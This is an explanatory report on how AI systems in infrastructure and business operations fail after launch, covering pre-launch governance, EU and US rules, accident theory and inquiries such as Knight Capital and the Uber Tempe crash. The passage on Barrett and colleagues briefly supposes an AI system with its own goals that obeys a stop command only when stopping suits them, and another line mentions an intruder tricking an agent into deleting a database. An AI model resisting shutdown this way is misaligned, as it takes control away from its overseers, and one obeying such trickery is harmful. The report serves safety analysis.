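# How AI Systems Fail After Launch in Infrastructure, Supply Chains and Business Operations

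## What has to be settled before an AI system goes live

Railways, grid operators, warehouses, banks and call centres now use AI systems for parts of their daily work. The systems predict demand, plan shifts and deliveries, count stock, monitor the road ahead of a vehicle, answer customers and, increasingly, make changes on their own to software and records. Some fail after launch. A forecast worsens for months before anyone notices, or a program alters records that nobody meant it to change. Sometimes staff decide to switch the system off and find that they can't, or that nobody on the shift still knows how to do the job by hand.

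Pre-deployment governance is what an organisation decides and tests before an AI system goes live. When a system fails after launch, a common diagnosis is that the organisation went live with basic questions about control still open. That diagnosis is easy to make in hindsight but hard to check. Much of the evidence comes from official inquiries, post-mortems (an organisation's own written account of an incident and its causes) and incident registers (public collections of reported AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database). These sources all start from something that went wrong, so they contain little about organisations that launched just as casually and had no trouble.

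The deployer and the supplier share the decisions. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own operations, and the supplier is the company that builds the system or provides it to the deployer. One company can be both.

### Four kinds of system

A forecasting model uses past data to produce a number or a warning, such as tomorrow's passenger count or an alert that a generator is likely to break down within the month. It changes only what appears on a screen until a person or another program acts on the forecast. A scheduler or optimiser produces a plan, such as which driver takes which route, how many staff work on Saturday, or how much power flows down each line. The plan moves people, goods or current as soon as somebody adopts it, and some schedulers send it out without waiting for approval. A perception system uses camera images, laser scans or other sensor readings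 to estimate what is present. That estimate might change an inventory record in a stockroom or control the brakes and steering in a driverless car. An AI agent, usually built on a language model, carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools. It can change anything its login gives it permission to change, such as customer accounts, purchase orders, program code or server settings.

In operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, some AI systems work closer to the equipment than others. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, places predictive models mostly in the layers that hold sensors, controllers and supervisory screens. Language models typically work in the business layers above, often on data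 exported from the plant.

How much an AI system can affect depends on what it is connected to as well as on its type. A planner can overrule a bad demand forecast, but if the same model is connected to automatic ordering, its errors can fill a warehouse with unwanted goods. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) therefore argue for assessing the whole arrangement of data, software, tools and human oversight. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure and the language model presents it as current. The technician believes it and makes the wrong repair, although no single component appears to have failed.

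The stakes also depend on whether an AI system works on a test copy or on the live software, data or equipment that current operations rely on.

### Six things to settle

Before launch, a deployer can settle who owns the system, what it may do, whether it works at the intended site, how anyone will notice if its performance declines, how to stop the system and carry on without it, and who approves later changes.

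The owner is a named person who is responsible for the system in operation and can order it shut down. Without an owner, each person who notices a problem can assume that someone else has the power to act. Naming one takes some work, because a single installation may involve the AI's manufacturer, the supplier of the plant equipment, a systems integrator and a managed-service company. CISA and its partners compare this to cloud computing, where customer and host divide responsibility, and advise operators to define clearly who is responsible for what and tell everyone involved.

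The next thing to settle is the limits of the system's authority. Authority covers what a person or system is allowed to decide or change, and who may overrule them. Permission is what the software technically lets a person or system do, and it may exceed their authority. Pan and colleagues suggest writing an agent's job description as carefully as a junior operator's, with permitted tools and targets, prohibited actions, conditions for stopping or asking for help, and actions that need human confirmation. The deployer then has to turn that document into permissions and independent checks that the agent cannot waive. Otherwise, the agent can delete or alter something that its instructions prohibit but its login allows it to change.

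Setting an AI system's authority includes deciding what role people will have in its decisions. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes four arrangements for critical infrastructure. A human "in the loop" must approve an action before it happens. A human "on the loop" watches a system that acts on its own and can interrupt it. A human "in command" sets goals and limits in advance, and under full automation nobody takes part in routine decisions. The paper accepts full automation for tasks such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds, where people are too slow, provided that the design itself assures safety. CISA and its partners are warier. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of plant without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them, and they hold that language models "almost certainly should not be used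 to make safety decisions". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an approval step adds nothing when the decision has to be made faster than a person could review it. In those cases, fixed limits around the AI system have to provide the protection.

Acceptance tests show whether the system works under local conditions, with the deployer's own equipment, data, staff and customers. If a deployer relies only on the supplier's tests, a system that worked elsewhere can fail the first time it encounters an unfamiliar layout, sensor or customer. CISA and its partners recommend testing first on purpose-built test infrastructure, then on realistic non-production systems with real hardware attached, and trying the system in production only after sufficient testing there. After launch, a staged rollout extends the system to more sites or users in steps, each conditional on the results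 of the last.

A test needs a pass mark. The guidance gives a fictional example of an AI system meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness. The example also requires false alarms to be rare and to come with enough context for operators to act on them without growing tired of them, but it gives no number for "rare". A supplier's accuracy figure does not provide that number. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 generators are about to fail, and that a model catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the healthy ones. Operators would receive about 59 alarms, of which only 9 are real, yet the supplier could truthfully call the model 95% accurate. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies ask operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones, which would require this calculation.

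After acceptance tests end, monitoring has to detect drift, a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation it has learned, that makes its outputs worse. A factory can cause drift by changing its production process. CISA and its partners recommend logging inputs and outputs, running statistical checks for outliers, and setting thresholds below which the plant reverts to non-AI control. They also want the log to identify the AI system separately from human users and other machines, so that investigators can tell which of them took each action. Without a threshold, whoever is watching the dashboard has to decide when to intervene, and performance can decline for a long time without anyone having a reason to do so.

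A stop halts an AI system's actions, including those already under way. Switching off an ordering agent, for example, does not recall the orders it has already sent. The fallback is the manual or simpler process that takes over, and rollback returns software or data to an earlier working state. CISA and its partners advise operators to include in their incident procedures how to bypass or replace the AI system, and to negotiate contracts that leave them in control of disabling AI features. They also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills that a fallback needs. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the draft profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes defining the conditions for disabling AI autonomy and regularly testing backups. Unless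 the operator tests the stop and the fallback together beforehand, they will first be used together in an emergency.

Later changes can undo everything settled so far, so they need to be controlled. Pan and colleagues say that when a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, the deployer must document the change and retest the affected parts, because earlier test results go out of date. Many of these changes come from the supplier. CISA and its partners advise operators to demand explicit details of AI features, an inventory of the software components, information on where the models run, and notice if the supplier discovers that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A deployer that also wants warning of ordinary model updates should put that in the contract, because an unannounced update can leave it running a system it has never tested.

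### Absent, on paper, or tested

An organisation can have settled any of these things to different degrees. For example, governance of how to stop a scheduler is absent if nobody in the control room has considered how to do it. It exists on paper if a manual contains the line "revert to manual dispatch". It has been tested if a shift has switched the scheduler off on a working evening, dispatched by telephone for three hours and written down what went wrong.

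The middle case causes the most trouble for anyone who studies failures, because an investigator who asks whether a procedure existed will be told that it did. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the same problem among companies preparing for European law. IAPP observes that teams point to an organisation chart and assume that this is enough, when the evidence of oversight is a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Most mid-sized companies also have a log retention policy, IAPP reports, but they often cannot prove that it covers the AI system in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

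Testing also has limits. A three-hour test of telephone dispatch on a quiet Tuesday is weak evidence of how the system will perform during a snowstorm, and results from before the last model update may not hold for the updated system.

### Failure, abandonment and attack

People often count two other events as failures in operation. One is the cancellation of a project because it did not save or earn enough money. The fictional generator model could predict breakdowns as specified and still miss its 15% savings target, and a sensible manager might then cancel it. Nothing would have malfunctioned, and no stop or fallback would have changed the result. Outsiders can find it hard to tell this kind of cancellation from a failure in operation, because a company that withdraws a system after embarrassing errors has a strong incentive to describe the decision as commercial.

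An AI system can also fail because someone attacks it. CISA and its partners ask operators to plan separately for malicious activity against an AI system and for failure of the system. Sharma and Pursiainen similarly distinguish vulnerabilities inside a system, such as worn hardware and software defects, from those that come from a changing environment or hostile interference. They add a mixed group, in which outside pressure exploits an inside weakness. If an intruder tricks an agent into deleting a database, the failure belongs to this mixed group, because the intruder caused the deletion but the deployer had given the agent permission to delete databases. Stops and fallbacks help with both attacks and other failures, whereas better acceptance tests of ordinary performance would do little against an intruder.

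### The rules in late 2026

The European Union has binding law on AI in critical infrastructure, but most of it does not apply yet. The American documents on the subject are guidance.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, these include AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Suppliers, which the Act calls providers, must meet requirements on documentation, robustness, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, and must design the system so that people can oversee it.

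The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition of a safety component, which decides who is covered. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, add that a system intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience does not have a safety function. A stock counter or a delivery scheduler will therefore usually fall outside the definition. An optimiser that steers power flows is harder to classify, because its supplier can call it an efficiency tool but its failure might still endanger people, which would make it a safety component.

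Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the instructions for use, provide competent human oversight, monitor operation, manage input data, keep logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents. They must also notify affected workers and their representatives. The text of the article, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires the people who oversee the system to have "the necessary competence, training and authority". *Obligations on deployers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, adds a duty to suspend use when it may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. These duties correspond fairly well to ownership, monitoring and the power to stop, but none requires the deployer to rehearse stopping the system or to keep a manual fallback in working order.

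All of this was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, according to the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL. For high-risk AI in products covered by EU product-safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. Industrial machinery moves to its own regulation, where equivalent requirements are due by that same date.

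A system already in use before the relevant date stays outside the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose suppliers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private grid operator could therefore install a system in November 2027 and run it for years without these duties. Whether it can will depend largely on which of the supplier's updates count as a significant design change.

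Some obligations already apply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, another law firm's note, lists prohibitions on certain practices, duties for general-purpose models and, generally from 2 August 2026, transparency duties. Deployers must also take measures to help their staff understand AI, but the Omnibus softened this duty, and they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

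Following the guidance by CISA and its partners is voluntary, according to its disclaimer. The agencies also acknowledge that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, which leaves plant operators with few technical standards of their own to test against.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, first released in January 2023, is also voluntary. It groups an organisation's work under four functions: govern (accountability and control of changes), map (the context of use), measure (testing and monitoring) and manage (reducing risks and improving). NIST is revising the framework and, in April 2026, released a concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), for a version aimed at critical infrastructure. The note lists fail-safe operation and graceful degradation among the needs this version should address, and describes its future contents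 as practices for operators "to consider". A deployer can still make such guidance binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract.

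## Safety theory: why people struggle to supervise automation

The EU's AI Act will require competent people to oversee high-risk systems. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people find it hard to stay competent once automation works well. She wrote mainly about process industries such as chemicals, where an operator in a control room watches automatic equipment and takes over if something goes wrong.

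### Hard cases without practice

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to operators. In practice, operators have to watch the equipment and take over in an emergency, and automation makes both jobs harder.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill. An experienced operator moves a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has only been watching screens may perform like a novice. Operators also have to take over when the process is already behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual.

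Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never have learned to do so. Operators also need to understand what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to work this out, but operators responding to an alarm don't have that much time.

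Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Alarms can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log helps less than one might expect, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than people, an operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

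Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator, although nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. A system that fails obviously can still provide the "graceful degradation" that NIST's 2026 concept note lists among the needs of critical infrastructure, if it raises an alarm each time it drops to a lower level of service.

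The paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and it does not measure how much skill operators lose or how quickly. But it suggests that the less often operators have to take over from an automated system, the more likely their skills are to have decayed. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

### Accidents that no single fault explains

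Well-trained operators can still misread a situation that nobody foresaw. The organisational theorist Charles Perrow developed his account of such accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Over half the core melted. The rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

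Perrow traces accidents like this to two properties of a system. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not expect. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly and rigidly that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough to understand. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argues that such systems will eventually have an accident that no amount of care could have prevented. He calls these accidents "normal", though they are rare, because they are inherent in the system.

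Connecting an AI system directly to operations can tighten the coupling. Automatic ordering, for example, removes the hours in which a planner might question a strange forecast. Sharma and Pursiainen apply Perrow's idea to infrastructure, where an AI failure can spread far from its origin, often through electricity or communications networks.

Perrow also identified a dilemma about who should control a system that is both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling favours central control, because responses must be fast and only people at the top of the organisation can see the whole system. But only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults, so complexity favours giving control to them. The only clear solution he found was to redesign the system, which would make it somewhat less efficient.

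Adding backups may not help much. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises much of Perrow's theory but agrees with him on this point. The space shuttle Challenger had a second rubber seal in case the first failed, but the failure of the first led to the failure of the second. Confidence in the backup had also helped persuade managers to launch. A deployer that uses one AI model to check another may face the same problem. If each model misses one error in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one error in a hundred. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so both would miss closer to one in ten.

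### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from accidents in which no component failed. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, extended its legs during descent, and the movement produced false signals in the landing sensors. Engineers expected such signals, but nobody had written them into the software's requirements. The software treated them as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a more everyday case on the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the cars were stuck on board until tow trucks arrived.

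Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person or a machine, acts on a process to keep it within safe limits and receives feedback on the result. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. Many accidents happen because that picture is wrong. Managers are controllers too, since they set limits for the people and machines below them and rely on reports to know whether those limits hold. Leveson and colleagues add that these arrangements change over time, so a system can move towards danger for years before a small event triggers an accident.

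The method of analysis that goes with STAMP is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). It has four steps:

1. Identify the losses to prevent and the hazards, the system states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back.
3. For each control action, find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out the scenarios that could bring those circumstances about.

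For the third step, *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four types of unsafe control action. A controller can fail to give a needed action or give one that causes a hazard. It can also act too early, too late or out of order, or apply an action for too long or stop it too soon.

### A warehouse agent that reorders stock

In a fictional warehouse, an AI agent orders goods from wholesalers. The losses to prevent are money tied up in goods nobody wants and customers being unable to get what they need. The main hazard is that stock, including goods on order, falls below what customers will buy before the next delivery or rises above what the warehouse can store and sell.

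The agent is the controller, and the stock is the process it controls. Its control actions are placing, changing and cancelling orders. The agent uses feedback from stock records, sales figures and delivery notices to estimate how much is on the shelves, how fast it sells and how long deliveries take. The inventory manager in turn controls the agent by setting its limits and pausing it when necessary, and gets feedback from a daily report and alerts.

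Suppose an AI purchasing agent may spend up to €5,000 without approval. Batteries are running low, so it prepares an order for €6,200 and sends it to a shared mailbox for approval. The buyer and the inventory manager each assume the other will handle it, and the batteries run out. Leveson and colleagues describe this pattern, in which two decision makers each think the other is acting. The deployer limited the agent's spending authority but didn't name anyone to decide on larger orders or set a deadline for an answer.

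A wholesaler starts selling water in cases of 12 instead of single bottles. An AI agent that needs 600 bottles orders 600 cases, which contain 7,200 bottles. The agent's permission exceeds its authority, because the ordering software lets it buy that much water although nobody meant it to. A maximum quantity for each product, enforced by the ordering software, would have blocked the order. Pan and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's authority like that of "an untrusted service account", a login for a program that security staff assume might misbehave.

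A warehouse sells 40 lamps a day, and its AI agent reorders when 200 remain because deliveries take five days. The wholesaler then moves its depot, and deliveries take twelve days. The agent still orders a sensible quantity, but it orders too late. Each time, the shelf is empty for seven days and the warehouse misses about 280 sales. This is drift, and nobody had set a monitoring threshold, such as three late deliveries in a row, at which a person must check the agent's assumptions.

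During a heatwave, the agent sets up a standing order for 300 fans a day. The weather cools, and sales fall to 40 a day. After ten days there are 2,600 surplus fans, and the manager pauses the agent. The fans keep arriving because the standing order is still active in the wholesaler's system, and the agent that could have cancelled it is paused. The deployer had a way to halt the agent, but it had not decided who would find and cancel the agent's open orders, or tested whether the wholesaler would accept the cancellation.

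The same four questions apply to the manager's control action, the command to pause the agent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) studies this upper loop, where a person controls a process that contains an AI system. Barrett and colleagues expect wrong timing and wrong duration to be especially hard to prevent, because people and AI can work at very different speeds. If a faulty agent sends an order every ten seconds and the manager needs five minutes to see the alert and respond, the agent sends 30 orders before it is paused. Their scenarios also include more exotic failures, such as a system with its own goals that obeys a stop command only when stopping does not interfere with those goals.

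Barrett and colleagues analyse only one simple kind of loop during operation. They leave out AI systems that act as automatic controllers, such as the warehouse agent that controls stock, and groups of interacting agents. They did not compare their framework with alternatives, and they know of no method that guarantees finding every hazard. The fourth step of STPA also depends heavily on the analyst. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure for this step, partly because newcomers get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

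### What 600 approvals a day require

Having a person approve every change before the agent makes it won't reliably prevent bad orders if reviewers don't have time to check each change properly. Suppose the agent proposes 600 changes a day, including new orders, altered quantities and cancellations. A proper check takes 4 minutes, because the reviewer has to look up the stock record, recent sales and existing orders. Checking every change would take 40 hours a day, but the warehouse's two reviewers have only 12 hours between them, or 1.2 minutes per change.

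If the reviewers spend 4 minutes on each change, they finish 180 a day and leave 420 waiting. After five days the queue holds 2,100 changes, which is nearly twelve more days of work for both of them. Many of the waiting orders will go through too late to be useful, so the approval step itself will cause empty shelves. If they clear the queue every day instead, they have 72 seconds per change, which is enough time to notice a strange number but not to check whether the stock record behind it is right. The log will still contain 600 human approvals a day, so the process will appear to have human oversight.

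Boredom makes this worse. If 6 of the 600 changes are harmful, a reviewer approves, on average, 99 acceptable changes for each harmful one. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cites comes from people watching a display, so it may not apply to reading proposals, which is more active work. Controlled experiments with people checking AI output are a better guide to how many errors reviewers catch.

The deployer could hire more people, but it would need seven reviewers working six hours each. It could slow the agent to 180 changes a day, which would follow Bainbridge's advice to have the computer work at a speed people can follow. Or it could let most changes through automatically and send only some to the reviewers. If they check 180 at random and catch every harmful change among them, about four of the six will still get through on average. Choosing the riskiest 180 should do better, but much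 of the protection then depends on the selection rule. A rule that flags unusual quantities would catch the 600 cases of water but miss the late lamp orders, because each of those orders looks ordinary.

Approval can therefore catch harmful changes only among those that reviewers have time to check properly. Fixed limits, monitoring and a tested way to stop the agent have to cover the rest. Before launch, a deployer can use the agent's expected output and a timed trial of the review to calculate whether reviewers will have enough time to check every change.

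### Organisations that rarely have accidents

Some organisations run dangerous and complicated operations for long periods with very few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) challenges the view that most such organisations will eventually fail spectacularly. It examines flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where the work is so complex that nobody on board can know every task. The ship has a steep formal hierarchy, but the researchers were surprised by how flexibly the crew worked within it from day to day, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

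Later researchers described the habits such organisations share. Members look for small signs of failure, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises and defer to experience over rank. On this view, organisations can solve the problems Bainbridge described by practising constantly to preserve skill, keeping spare staff who can step in and giving whoever sees the danger first the authority to act.

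Leveson and colleagues doubt that these lessons transfer easily. The original researchers chose organisations with good safety records, so their studies cannot show that the organisations' habits produced those records. The organisations also had unusual advantages. They understood their technology almost completely, it changed slowly over decades, and safety was close to being their purpose. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. Air traffic control, another common example, is loosely coupled by design, with separate sectors and wide spacing between aircraft. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original studies looked at units within larger organisations, such as the flight deck, which may not represent the whole.

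A warehouse that uses an AI agent has few of these advantages. Its supplier may update the model several times a year, its staff cannot inspect how the model reaches a decision, and its purpose is to sell goods. The warehouse can still copy the practice sessions, and perhaps give its staff the sailor's authority to abort.

That authority works on a carrier because an aborted landing almost always leaves everyone safer. At a busy airport, aborting a landing can be dangerous. Leveson and colleagues mention pilots who broke off a landing and came too close to another aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. A deployer has to know whether stopping an AI system is safe before giving every employee the power to do it. Pausing new orders for an hour would do little harm in most warehouses, so anyone on the shift could have that power. If the agent is paused but its standing orders continue, somebody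 has to be able to cancel them.

### Explaining afterwards and predicting beforehand

Critics complain that theories of accidents can explain any outcome after the event, and Leveson and colleagues say this of both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers. A plane crash appears to support Perrow, while a long decline in crashes appears to support his opponents. Near misses with nuclear weapons can be read as evidence of either luck or good defences.

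Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred industries' positions on his chart of complexity and coupling partly from how often they had accidents. The chart also predicts accidents poorly. Leveson and colleagues point out that commercial aviation, which Perrow placed in the chart's most dangerous quarter, has a remarkably low accident rate, while mining, which he rated as less complex and less tightly coupled, has historically been very dangerous.

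Perrow can answer that his theory covers only the rare accidents that arise from unexpected interactions. He classes Chernobyl, Challenger and the Bhopal chemical disaster as avoidable mistakes. But if a theorist decides after each accident whether it counts, no accident can refute the theory. A fairer test would be to measure complexity and coupling first and then count accidents. Perrow cites research by Wolf and Berniker that measured both properties in the petrochemical industry and, by his account, supported his theory.

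STAMP is open to the same complaint. Leveson and colleagues count policies, shared values and organisational culture as forms of control, so an investigator can describe almost any accident as a failure of control. The warehouse scenarios lead back to missing decisions partly because STPA requires analysts to look for them. Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older techniques, analysts using STPA found every scenario the others found and many more. They also say that in some cases only those using STPA identified the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. These claims come from the method's developers, who refer readers to presentations at their workshops for evidence. A longer list of scenarios is also more likely to include the right one, and the list gives no probability for any of them.

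Bainbridge's claims are easier to test because researchers can measure how much slower operators become after six months without practice, or how many more planted errors reviewers miss when they have 72 seconds instead of 4 minutes.

Perrow described how hindsight can mislead accident investigators. US safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it leaked toxic gas. After the leak, they returned and called it an accident waiting to happen. Perrow observes that when investigators find two conditions at the site of an accident, they blame those conditions, and nobody examines the plants that had both and ran without trouble. Similarly, an investigator who finds that a failed AI system had no tested stop would need to examine systems that also lacked one but ran without trouble before blaming its absence for the failure.

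## Official inquiries: who was in charge, and why stopping failed

Official investigators also work with hindsight, but they can establish what happened and in what order. Financial regulators and accident investigators can obtain e-mails, software logs and interviews that companies rarely publish, and use them to trace a loss or a death back to earlier decisions. They cannot tell from one case how typical it was.

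### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a fault in its trading software, and lost more than $460 million. The software was not AI, because it followed fixed rules and learned nothing from data. Knight is nevertheless the best-documented case of a failed stop, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed both the fault and what staff did while it was running. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the SEC's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

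Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders for shares into smaller orders and send them to stock exchanges. The router had a function called Power Peg, which used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was filled, and nobody retested it after the change.

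In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once activated it. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check, and nobody noticed. The exchange's programme did not begin until 1 August, so installing the code gradually did not let Knight watch a few servers handle the new orders before relying on all eight.

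The first signs of trouble came before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automatic e-mails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading began at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg and kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded the customers' orders as complete, but that information never reached the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute the fault ran.

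Senior staff saw an enormous position building up as soon as the market opened. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, but the software did not enforce it. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and the screen lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

Knight had no procedure for an incident like this, and its technology staff searched for the fault while the router went on trading, although they did not need to understand the fault to disconnect the router. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This restored the earlier software, which still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it, so those seven servers began to send unwanted orders too. The SEC concluded that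 technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Much of Knight's governance was a formality. When a rule on brokers' access to markets took effect in 2011, compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that Knight complied, but did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Later that year, one trading desk accidentally used leftover test data on a live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders. Another group at the firm even had some trading strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

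The SEC found that a second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. This is plausible, because anyone who compared the eight servers would probably have seen the difference. But the SEC was judging whether Knight had followed a rule, and it did not count how many brokers had installed software safely without such a check. The case for an automatic limit on the router is stronger. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit within the first second, before anyone watching the screen could react.

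Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges. According to the SEC (2013), this was its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### The test car in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An AI system was driving, and an operator in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Uber had divided the work between software, operator and company.

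The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres, Uber had programmed the software to suppress braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took control. The software did not alert the operator during that second, while the car travelled nearly 19 metres. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. By then the software could not avoid a collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a collision.

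The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. It listed the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

The NTSB also found that Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against their complacency contributed to the crash. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. It could have used its camera recordings to check whether operators were paying attention, but it rarely did. It had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking during tests, without fully replacing them. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

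Uber relied on the operator to stop the car in an emergency, but designed its software to wait a second before alerting her. Bainbridge's account of monitoring suggests why relying on her was risky even without that delay. The NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation, which a company can plan for.

The NTSB determines probable cause but does not assign fault or blame, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, still placed much of the responsibility on Uber. Insurance Journal (2019) quotes him describing the crash as "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

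### Who answers for a chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided who was responsible to a customer for a chatbot's wrong answer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page that excluded applications made after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a refund, which Air Canada refused.

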